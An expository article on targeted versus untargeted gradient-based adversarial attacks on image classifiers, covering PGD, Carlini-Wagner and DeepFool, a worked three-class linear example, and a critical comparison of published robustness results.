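# Targeted and untargeted gradient-based adversarial attacks, and the role of the target label

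## What targeted and untargeted attacks compute

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most attackers use gradients to make one. They take a copy of the classifier, calculate how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and change the pixels accordingly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the changed image receives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it receives the specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. For a picture of a ship, an untargeted attack aims for any label other than "ship", while a targeted attack might aim for "dog". Researchers run both kinds to find out how easily a classifier fails, and some also train classifiers on the resulting images to make them fail less easily, which is called adversarial training.

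### Logits, softmax and loss

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these the classifier computes one score per class. The scores are its logits, $z_1,\dots,z_C$ for $C$ classes, and the class with the highest logit is the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

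$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_C}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on a label $c$ is $L(x,c)=-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives $c$ on input $x$. The loss is zero when $p_c$ is 1, 0.69 when it is a half, and 2.30 when it is a tenth, and it grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches zero. In training, $c$ is the true label, but the formula works for any label, so a targeted attack can use its target label as $c$.

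An attacker cares about the ranking of the logits, and the loss is a proxy for it. With ten classes, a loss on the true label below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class then has more than half the probability. A loss above 2.30 guarantees a mistake, because some other class must then have more than a tenth. Between these values, the prediction could be right or wrong. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, therefore judge success by the highest wrong logit minus the true one, and count an untargeted attack as successful once that difference reaches zero.

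### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace the ship with a dog. So the attack has a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change it may make, measured in a specified norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 as the reference budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. These budgets allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 (about 3% of the range) gives a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity budget. Neither norm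 closely matches what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly, and they use these norms because most earlier work did.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack under a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test. It begins with a random start: the attacker picks a point uniformly at random from the allowed region around the original image $x$. Then it repeats one update,

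$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^{k}\pm\alpha\,g^{k}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $g^k$ comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $\Pi$ is the projection. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives both parts for both norms. Under L-infinity, $g^k$ is the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$ (unless its gradient is zero), and the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of where it started. Under L2, $g^k$ is the gradient divided by its own length, so the whole image moves a distance $\alpha$, and if the total change has grown longer than $\varepsilon$ the projection shrinks it back to length $\varepsilon$. Either way, a final clip keeps the pixel values valid.

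Both versions use the gradient's direction and discard its size. A small gradient therefore produces as long a step as a large one, and PGD's steps do not shrink once the label has changed.

(The name is a little confusing, since an untargeted attack climbs the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss, and *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that people say PGD even when the sign is ascent.)

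The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks inside the allowed region. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region would be, yet with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better peaks. In later, more cautious work, Scionis and colleagues pool several attacks because different attacks, or even different settings of one attack, can return different answers for the same image.

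The attack normally runs for a fixed number of steps and does not stop early if the label changes. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they took 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Each of these steps had size 2, within a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, shows that most of an untargeted run can come after the first mistake. He recorded 20-step runs, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of a quarter of the budget, on small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. On the network with ordinary training, the first mistake came at the first update in the vast majority of runs. The average loss kept rising during the remaining nineteen updates until it levelled off. If the attack had stopped at the first mistake, it would have returned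 a point at most one step across the boundary. On the networks with adversarial training, many images were never misclassified during the twenty updates.

### Three uses of one update

The sign of the update and the label in the loss can both vary. Let $y$ be the true label, $t$ a wrong label, and $g(y)$ and $g(t)$ the normalised gradients of the loss on those labels. Three of the combinations of sign and label matter here.

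| Computation | Step before projection | Best outcome within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the true label | $x+\alpha\,g(y)$ | $p_y$ as low as possible, whichever class gains |
| Lower the loss on a wrong label | $x-\alpha\,g(t)$ | $p_t$ as high as possible |
| Lower the loss on the true label | $x-\alpha\,g(y)$ | $p_y$ as high as possible |

The usual untargeted attack ascends the loss on the true label, and the usual targeted attack descends the loss on a chosen target label. Descending the loss on the true label makes the classifier more confident in the right answer when it already classifies the image correctly, so it is not an attack. It is a useful comparison because it differs from the targeted attack only in the label and from the untargeted attack only in the sign.

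In software, targeted and untargeted attacks can differ by a single argument. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the Python attack library secml-torch, leaves the target empty for the untargeted attack and sets it to 5, the label for "dog", for the targeted one. The tutorial also doubles the budget and the number of steps for the targeted runs and attacks only five images, so its success rates don't show which goal is harder.

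With only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same. Any probability the true class loses goes to the other class, so increasing the loss for the true label moves the image in the same direction as decreasing the loss for the other label. Normalisation removes any difference in gradient size. The choice of target label matters only when there are three or more classes.

A targeted attack has a stricter success condition than an untargeted one. The target's logit must exceed every other logit, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* notes that a third class lying between the true class and the target may get in the way. An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong logit exceeds the true one, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The untargeted computation does not necessarily find errors more often, however, because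 it follows a different path and can miss an error that the targeted computation finds.

An attacker can choose the direction of the search separately from the test for success. Scionis and colleagues do this in their targeted runs, where the target label only guides the search and any wrong label counts as success.

### Three measures of depth

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Two lower-ranked classes can also tie, but crossing such a tie does not change the predicted label. Carrying an image "deep" into another class means moving it far from every decision boundary. This depth could be measured in at least three ways.

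One measure is the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. It is the easiest to compute, but it can be confused with how far the true class trails the top class. Suppose a picture of a ship has logits of 6 for dog, 5.9 for cat and −4 for ship. The true class trails by 10 and the loss on the true label is large, but the logit margin is only 0.1. The image is very close to the boundary between dog and cat, and far from being classified as a ship again.

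Another quantity is input distance, the length of the smallest change (in a stated norm) that would move the image to the nearest boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the L2 distance is exactly $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_2$, where $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ is the difference between the two logits. The distance is therefore the margin, $|f(x)|$, divided by the steepness of the logit difference, $\lVert w\rVert_2$. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the boundaries and distances unchanged. In a deep network, the steepness also varies across inputs, so one image can have a larger margin than another and still be closer to a boundary.

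The remaining measure is closeness to real images of the class, which can be compared in pixels or in the network's internal representation. In pixels, the budget largely determines the result. A ship image attacked within an L2 budget of 0.5 is at most 0.5 away from a real picture of a ship, whatever label the network now gives it. A high score for a class also does not show that an image resembles that class. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces images that no person could recognise but that networks assigned to a class with at least 99.6% certainty. A more recent paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggests a reason to expect this mismatch between score and resemblance. If a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, an attack can activate them in combinations that natural images do not produce.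 The paper tests the packing account on toy models and image classifiers, but presents the point about natural images only as an implication.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

PGD is a fixed-budget attack: it makes its loss as extreme as it can within $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and seeks the smallest change that alters the label,

$$\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)\neq y,$$

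or, in a targeted version, subject to the label being $t$.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack of this kind. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, uses the formula above to step directly to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because each step aims exactly for the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the final change by slightly more than one to cross it.

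According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the main finding of the 2015 experiments was that almost all test images lie very close to a boundary for common image classifiers. Durgule's results from 2026 suggest that this is still true of networks trained in the ordinary way, but much less so of adversarially trained ones. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, his ordinary network classified none of 10,000 test images correctly, while a network trained on attacks of that size classified 73% correctly.

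Carlini and Wagner's attack is targeted. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty, and, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, explain, a binary search picks the weight. The penalty uses logits directly instead of cross-entropy. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives it as

$$\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\,-\kappa\right).$$

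The penalty falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others and becomes constant once its lead reaches $\kappa$, a number the attacker sets. Moving the image further past the boundary then adds distance without reducing the penalty. With $\kappa=0$, the image ends up barely across the boundary, where a slight further change may undo the attack. In their results tables, Mądry and colleagues use "CW" for attacks that minimise this penalty with PGD, so the initials there refer to a loss used within a fixed-budget attack.

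A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, and Scionis and colleagues use these distances to calculate robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack, at every budget at once. A fixed-budget evaluation such as AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, measures robust accuracy at a single budget. The distances are upper bounds because a better search might find a smaller change, so a weak attack makes an image look further from the boundary than it is. Each design can also be converted into the other. For example, Scionis and colleagues turn a variant of PGD into a minimum-norm attack by shrinking its budget after each success and widening it after each failure.

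The objective of a minimum-norm attack makes a successful attack end just past a boundary, or at a lead of about $\kappa$ if the attacker asked for one. PGD has no such built-in stopping place, so the choice of label raises two questions: which label makes the attack succeed within a given budget, and whether the point ends up just over the boundary it crossed, beside another boundary, or far from all of them. On the first question, Carlini and Wagner already described an untargeted attack in a 2016 footnote as a more efficient and often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the closest result.

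## A worked example with three classes in a plane

It is hard to see why an attack on a deep network succeeds with one label and fails with another, because the logits depend on thousands of pixel values. A linear classifier with three classes and two input values is small enough to work through by hand. Even in this classifier, an untargeted attack can miss an error that a targeted attack finds, and the choice of label can change how far the attack moves the point past a boundary.

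### The untargeted and targeted directions

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, $z_k = w_k\cdot x+b_k$. The weight vector $w_k$ is the gradient of the logit: it points in the direction in which $z_k$ rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise. Written in logits, the cross-entropy loss on a label $c$ is

$$L(x,c)=-z_c+\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

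The gradient of $-z_c$ is $-w_c$. The gradient of the logarithm is $\sum_k p_k w_k$, the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to one, the two parts combine into $\sum_k p_k(w_k-w_c)$. An untargeted attack moves along this gradient with $c=y$, and a targeted attack moves against it with $c=t$:

$$d_{\text{untargeted}}=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k-w_y),\qquad d_{\text{targeted}}=\sum_k p_k\,(w_t-w_k).$$

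The untargeted direction combines the directions toward the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's current probability. A class with almost no probability therefore hardly affects the result, even if its boundary is close. In the targeted direction, $w_t$ appears in every term, so the target shapes the direction even when its probability is close to zero.

With two classes, the formulas reduce to $p_t(w_t-w_y)$ and $p_y(w_t-w_y)$, which differ only in length, so the two attacks coincide. Malware detection is a practical case. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on detectors that label files as either malicious or benign, so a file no longer labeled malicious must be labeled benign.

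For a network, the formulas stay the same, except that $w_k$ becomes $\nabla_x z_k(x)$, the gradient of logit $k$ at the current image. Croce and Hein (2020) give the untargeted gradient in this form in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The logit gradients change as the attack changes the image.

### Three classes and a budget of 0.55

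Let the input be a point $(x_1,x_2)$, and let the three logits be

$$z_{\text{true}}=0,\qquad z_A=-1+1.5\,x_1,\qquad z_B=-10+20\,x_2.$$

The attack starts at the origin, where the logits are 0, −1 and −10 and the probabilities are about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003. The L2 budget is 0.55, so the allowed region is a disc of that radius.

The distance to a wrong class's boundary is again the logit gap divided by the steepness, which is now the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. *DeepFool* computes this distance for every wrong class and steps toward the nearest boundary. The distance is 1/1.5, or 0.667, for A and 10/20, or 0.5, for B. B's logit gap is ten times as large as A's, but that gap closes more than thirteen times as fast, so B's boundary is nearer and the budget is large enough to reach it but not A's.

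The untargeted direction at the origin is $(1.5\,p_A,\;20\,p_B)$, or about (0.403, 0.0007), which is within a tenth of a degree of the $x_1$ axis. B's logit is much steeper, but A has about 8,100 times as much probability, so A's component of the direction is about 600 times larger. The attack therefore moves along the axis to the edge of the disc and stops near (0.55, 0), where A's logit is −0.175 and the true class still has the highest score.

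More steps would not help. The gradient there points almost straight out of the disc, so each new step leaves the disc and the projection puts the point back. The loss has risen from 0.31 to 0.61, but this is only a local maximum, since the loss at (0, 0.55) is 1.41.

An attacker can also use the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. At the origin the highest wrong logit is A's, so this attack follows $w_A$ and B has no influence. The table gives the result of each attack when it starts at the origin and takes small steps.

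| Attack | End point | Logit of A | Logit of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | (0.55, 0.00) | −0.175 | −10.0 | True class |
| Untargeted, margin loss | (0.55, 0.00) | −0.175 | −10.0 | True class |
| Targeted at A | (0.55, 0.00) | −0.175 | −10.0 | True class |
| Targeted at B | (−0.01, 0.55) | −1.02 | 1.0 | B |

So a targeted attack can also fail where another would have succeeded, if the attacker picks the wrong target. Only the attack aimed at B finds the error. (Its end point is slightly left of the axis because raising B's probability also means lowering A's.)

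The choice of label affects whether an attack succeeds only for budgets between 0.5 and 0.667. Below 0.5, no perturbation can reach a wrong class. Above 0.667, all four attacks cause an error, although the first three cause the point to be classified as A rather than B.

### What a random start changes

PGD's random start can rescue the untargeted attack. The two components of its direction are proportional to $1.5\,e^{-1+1.5x_1}$ and $20\,e^{-10+20x_2}$. They are equal on the line

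$$x_2=0.32+0.075\,x_1,$$

so a start with $x_2$ above about 0.32 moves mainly toward B from the first step. About 15% of the disc lies above this line.

Some lower starts also end near B. From (0, 0.25), the attack first moves mostly toward A. But each rise of 0.1 in $x_2$ multiplies B's pull by more than seven, while the same move in $x_1$ raises A's by only 16%, so the path bends upward and finishes beyond B's boundary. From (0, 0.2), the path bends too late to reach B. With very small steps, roughly a quarter of random starts end in B. The margin attack reaches B less often because it moves toward B only if B already has the higher logit of the two wrong classes. This requires $x_2$ above about 0.45, which holds for about one start in twenty.

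The attack aimed at B doesn't depend on its starting point in this way. In a linear classifier, the loss on any label is convex in the input, meaning that its graph curves upward like a bowl. A targeted attack minimizes the loss on the target label, so with suitable steps it approaches the lowest loss in the disc from any start. An untargeted attack maximizes the loss on the true label, and where it reaches the edge of the disc depends on where it began.

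*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example with three classes and a single input value. Only one wrong class can be reached within the budget, at the left end of the allowed interval. The margin loss also rises toward the right end, where the classifier is still correct. A run that starts in the right half goes right and fails, so two random starts succeed 75% of the time. Aiming one of two runs at each wrong label always succeeds.

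They prove a general version of this for a linear classifier and a convex allowed region. In a multi-targeted attack, the attacker makes one run for each wrong label $t$, and each run maximises $z_t-z_y$. Because this difference is linear, ascent cannot get stuck at a lower peak, so if the region contains an error, at least one run finds one. The guarantee applies only to runs that maximise logit differences. A run that minimises cross-entropy on the target also lowers the logits of classes other than $t$ and $y$, so it may not end where the target's lead over the true class is greatest.

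Gowal and colleagues tested the untargeted attack on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving it two starts on each. The attack succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an error existed. Its success rate was 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach and 100% when both were. The untargeted attack is therefore weakest against a classifier that leaves few wrong classes within reach, which is what a defender hopes to achieve.

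The example in the plane depends on the L2 norm. Under L-infinity, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the small component toward B would move the input as far as the large component toward A. The untargeted cross-entropy attack would reach the corner (0.55, 0.55) and succeed with label B. The margin attack would still fail from the origin, because its gradient has no $x_2$ component. In the one-dimensional example of Gowal and colleagues, the norm makes no difference because the attack can only go left or right.

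### How much of this carries over to networks

The linear example is a fair guide only if a network's logit gradients stay roughly constant within the budget. In 2024, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir tested this in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* on networks built to resist attacks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They report that a linear approximation made at the original image still predicted the output well after random or adversarial steps. They use this approximation to rank targets by logit gap divided by steepness, the ratio that favours B in this example. Gowal and colleagues found that several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were also almost linear near test images, but that a well-known MNIST network was not. Their guarantee no longer applies without that linearity, and they construct cases in which the untargeted attack is more likely to succeed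 than the targeted one.

In networks, the scale of the logits also matters. Dividing every logit in the three-class example by ten leaves the boundaries in place but makes the probabilities more even. The untargeted direction at the origin then leans toward B by more than five to one, and the attack that failed before succeeds. The untargeted direction therefore depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its boundaries.

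Very high confidence also causes a numerical problem. When $p_y$ is close to 1, every term of the untargeted sum is close to zero, while the targeted sum stays near $w_t-w_y$. Normalising can rescale a tiny gradient, but not if the computer has already rounded it to zero. Croce and Hein showed this in 2020 on a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every component of the untargeted gradient was exactly zero. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

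More recent work suggests that such extreme cases are uncommon. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rescale the logits at every step, using the gap between the top two. This cut measured robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12% on one CIFAR-10 network, but on the other fourteen tested at the same L-infinity budget, the drop was between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. They attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors. That may be only part of the explanation, because rescaling also changes the weight of each class in the sum, and in the three-class example this change alone makes a failing attack succeed.

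In that example, a better search for high loss would have found the error. Sometimes the problem is the loss itself. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the true label has 30% of the probability and the best wrong label has 20%, so the network is still correct at a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true label has 35% but a single wrong label has 57%, so the network is wrong at a loss of only 1.057. An attack that only maximises the loss would select the first image, even though the network classifies it correctly. That image has less probability on the true label, but the rest is spread over many wrong labels, and none of them exceeds the true label.

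To see how common this is, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which cross-entropy PGD failed and another attack succeeded. They found 190 such images on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, when the other attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss. PGD's failed versions of these images had an average loss 0.105 higher than the other attack's successful versions. Across their settings, they put the rate at 1.5% to 3%.

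Carlini and Wagner's loss and PGD each find errors that the other misses. On a larger network, Carlini and Wagner's loss found errors on 1.57% of images where PGD failed, and PGD found errors on 1.84% of images where Carlini and Wagner's loss failed. Liu and colleagues' method first lowers the true label's probability and then lowers those of the competing labels one by one, so that the probability collects on a single wrong class. On the larger network, it succeeded on 58.79% of images, against 56.55% for PGD. For networks like this one, choosing a better loss gains a couple of percentage points, far less than the difference between complete failure and complete success in the plane example.

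### How far past the boundary the point goes

With a budget of 0.55, the attack aimed at B ends 0.05 past B's boundary. With a budget of 2, it ends near (−0.04, 2), about 1.5 past the boundary, and B's lead over the true class grows from 1 to 30. In a linear classifier, an attack that moves straight across a boundary uses nearly all of its remaining budget to move farther past it.

A minimum-norm attack also picks B, because B's boundary is nearest, but it stops at a distance of 0.5 regardless of the budget. *DeepFool*, which overshoots by 2%, would stop at 0.51, where B is ahead by 0.2.

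The untargeted PGD attack with a budget of 2 also causes an error, ending at about (2, 0), where the label is A. This point is 1.33 past the boundary between A and the true class but only 0.60 from the boundary between A and B, because a short move upward raises B's steep logit above A's. The point's logit margin of 2 compares A only with the true class, so it doesn't reflect how close B is. An attack aimed at A ends at almost the same point. A targeted attack therefore doesn't necessarily go deeper than an untargeted one, since the depth depends on which class's region the point enters and which regions border it. Establishing which pattern is common in trained networks requires measurements on those networks.

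Finally, suppose the update lowers the loss on the true label. The point then moves from the origin to about (−0.55, 0), away from A. A's logit falls to −1.825 and the logit margin grows from 1 to 1.825, but B's boundary is still about 0.5 away, so an attacker who aims at B needs almost the same budget as before.

If the point moves down instead, to (0, −0.55), the logit margin stays at 1, because A is still the runner-up and its logit has not changed. But the nearest boundary is now A's, at a distance of 0.667. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a classifier margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the boundary. The classifier in this example is not margin-consistent, because (−0.55, 0) has the larger margin of the two points but is nearer to a boundary.

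## How much it costs to reach one chosen label

In the three-class example, B's region begins 0.5 from the starting point and A's begins 0.667 away, so an attacker who insists on A needs a change a third larger than one who accepts any error. Trained networks show the same kind of gap, but papers describe it in ways that seem to conflict only because they compare different things. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) cites Carlini and Wagner for the view that targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) for the view that they are much weaker.

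### What each paper claims

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. An attacker who can reach any label can choose which error the model makes, which an attacker who can only cause some error may be unable to do. Carlini and Wagner don't claim that targeted attacks succeed more often or need smaller changes, and their own measurements show that most labels take larger changes to reach than the nearest one.

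Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2017 contest in which entrants submitted attack programs without knowing which classifiers they would face. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 ImageNet-style images, with L-infinity perturbation limits from 4/255 to 16/255. An untargeted attack scored for any wrong label, but a targeted attack scored only when the defence gave the target label. The best untargeted entry succeeded 78% of the time and the best targeted entry 40%.

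The remark that targeted attacks are "much weaker" comes from a passage on worst-case scores, where "worst case" means the defence against which an attack did worst. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence. The winning untargeted attack scored 14% against its most difficult opponent, and no untargeted attack scored more than 34% on this measure. Lindqvist takes "worst case" to mean the hardest target label, which is how Carlini and Wagner use the phrase. (A minimum over about a hundred defences is also fragile. A single classifier that never output the target labels, for whatever reason, would give every targeted attack a zero.)

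The contest also tested transfer, meaning whether an attack built on one network works on another. The team that won both attack tracks found that its targeted images did not transfer, so it built them to fool a few widely used networks. The gap between 78% and 40% therefore reflects both the difficulty of transfer and the difficulty of reaching a chosen label.

### Why a target has to beat every other class

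With ten classes, the target's logit $z_t$ must exceed the other nine, so the smallest of the nine differences $z_t-z_i$ must be positive. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a penalty, the most effective of the seven losses they compared, that depends on this smallest difference. With $\kappa=0$, the penalty reaches zero only when the target's logit is at least as large as every other logit.

A third class can increase the distance an input must move to reach the target label. Suppose the input is a single number $u$ that starts at 0, and the logits are 0 for the true class, $-1+2u$ for class A and $-3+3u$ for the target. The classifier makes its first error at $u=0.5$, where A's logit passes the true class's. The target's logit passes the true class's at $u=1$, but it doesn't pass A's until $u=2$. If the loss compared the target only with the true class, the attack would therefore appear to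 succeed at half the distance needed. Such a loss is fine for finding errors, since the input is already misclassified at $u=1$, but it doesn't establish that the attacker can obtain the chosen label.

The set of misclassified inputs is the union of the regions of all the wrong labels. So if $d_t$ is the exact distance to the region of label $t$, the exact untargeted distance is

$$d_{\text{any}}=\min_{t\neq y} d_t .$$

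Reaching a chosen wrong label takes a perturbation at least as large as the smallest one that causes any error. How much larger it must be for a typical target depends on the network and has to be measured.

### Easiest, average and hardest labels

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner ran their minimum-norm attack on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked every wrong label and recorded the easiest, the hardest and a random one, which they call the average case. The table gives the mean L2 distances on undefended networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack always reached its target label. The last column gives the results of their own run of DeepFool, an untargeted attack.

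| Dataset | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

Reaching a random label takes a perturbation 1.3 times as large as reaching the easiest one on MNIST, 1.9 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 3 times as large on ImageNet. One plausible reason for the large gap on ImageNet is that many of its thousand classes are similar, so the nearest wrong label is usually very near. Under L-infinity the ImageNet gap is smaller, with a perturbation of 0.004 for the easiest label and 0.006 for a random one.

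The network in the CIFAR-10 row was only 80% accurate, and an image that it already misclassifies needs no change to count as an error. If a fifth of the images contributed zeros, reaching the easiest label would take an average change of about 0.21 on the rest. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network classified correctly, and they sampled 100 wrong labels instead of trying all 999. They may have missed the easiest label for many images, in which case the true gap is larger. They also title the third ImageNet column "least likely", although their text describes the hardest of the sampled labels.

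The DeepFool column shows that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of goal. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed a larger change to cause any error than Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to reach the hardest label.

Weak attacks also make target labels look harder to reach than they are. The fast gradient sign method takes one full-sized step along the sign of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 it reached the easiest label for 99% of images, a random label for 51% and the hardest for 1%, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the best step size. When they divided the step into many small ones, all three rates rose to 100%. The choice of loss has a similar effect. On MNIST, a loss that compared probabilities succeeded on 80% of images for the easiest label, 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest. A loss that made the same comparison with logits succeeded on every image in all three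 cases.

### The least-likely label

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced another choice of target, the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability on the original image, because they wanted more interesting mistakes. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas targeting the least likely label might change it from a dog to an airplane.

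The least-likely label is not always the hardest to reach. In the plane example, B has the nearest boundary even though it starts with a probability of 0.00003, because its logit rises steeply.

The companion paper *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares two iterated attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. One attack raises the loss on the true label, and the other lowers the loss on the least-likely label. They are otherwise identical. The network had received no adversarial training and classified 78.3% of unmodified images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after each attack, so any error counts as success. The L-infinity budgets are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

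| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Toward the least-likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The untargeted attack stops improving after the smallest budget, while the targeted attack leaves the network with almost no correct predictions. This may be because the untargeted search is drawn toward classes that are already probable, or because its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Neither problem affects a search toward a fixed label in the same way. The table counts all errors, so a targeted attack counts as successful even if it lands in a wrong class other than its target.

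In 2016 a targeted search caused more errors than an untargeted one, but in the 2017 contest targeted attacks scored far lower than untargeted ones. The scoring rule and the need for transfer are enough to explain the reversal.

### The Target Training comparison

In 2021, Lindqvist tried to settle the question by experiment before testing a defence called Target Training. The networks were small and undefended, and had 99.1% accuracy on MNIST and 84.3% on CIFAR-10. Each targeted attack aimed at a random wrong label. The table gives their accuracy under attack.

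| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, $\kappa=0$ | 98.3% | 0.8% | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, $\kappa=40$ | 99.0% | 0.8% | 85.7% | 7.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 98.6% | 94.2% | 72.7% | 23.6% |
| PGD | 96.4% | 90.7% | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 96.4% | 90.7% | 46.4% | 17.6% |

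No targeted attack lowered MNIST accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points, while the untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks reduced it to below 1%. Lindqvist concludes that targeted attacks are much weaker.

The table is poor evidence for that. An attack that reaches a wrong label causes an error, so a remaining accuracy of 98.3% means that nearly all of the targeted Carlini-Wagner runs failed. Carlini and Wagner had reached a random label on all their MNIST images with the same L2 attack. Lindqvist used different networks and a shorter search, limited to 1,000 iterations. The shorter search probably doesn't explain the difference, because Carlini and Wagner found that their optimiser usually came within 5% of its best result by then.

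Other entries suggest a fault in the set-up. With $\kappa=40$, the targeted attack raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.3% to 85.7%, although an attack should lower accuracy. On MNIST, 40 steps of PGD left exactly the same accuracy as a single step. PGD's budget there was 0.3, which should have been enough to reach most labels on an undefended network, since Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.23 on average for the hardest digit. Yet even in the untargeted run, the network still classified 90.7% of images correctly.

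### How the gap changes with image size

ImageNet images are much larger than those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they also differ in subject and number of classes, so comparing these datasets doesn't isolate the effect of image size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, isolated it by shrinking the same pictures to squares with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 kinds of dish; and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made a picture.

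For every set and size, they trained MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder. Each of these four architectures had four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression applied to its inputs, and with denoising applied to its inputs. This made 192 networks, each trained at a single size.

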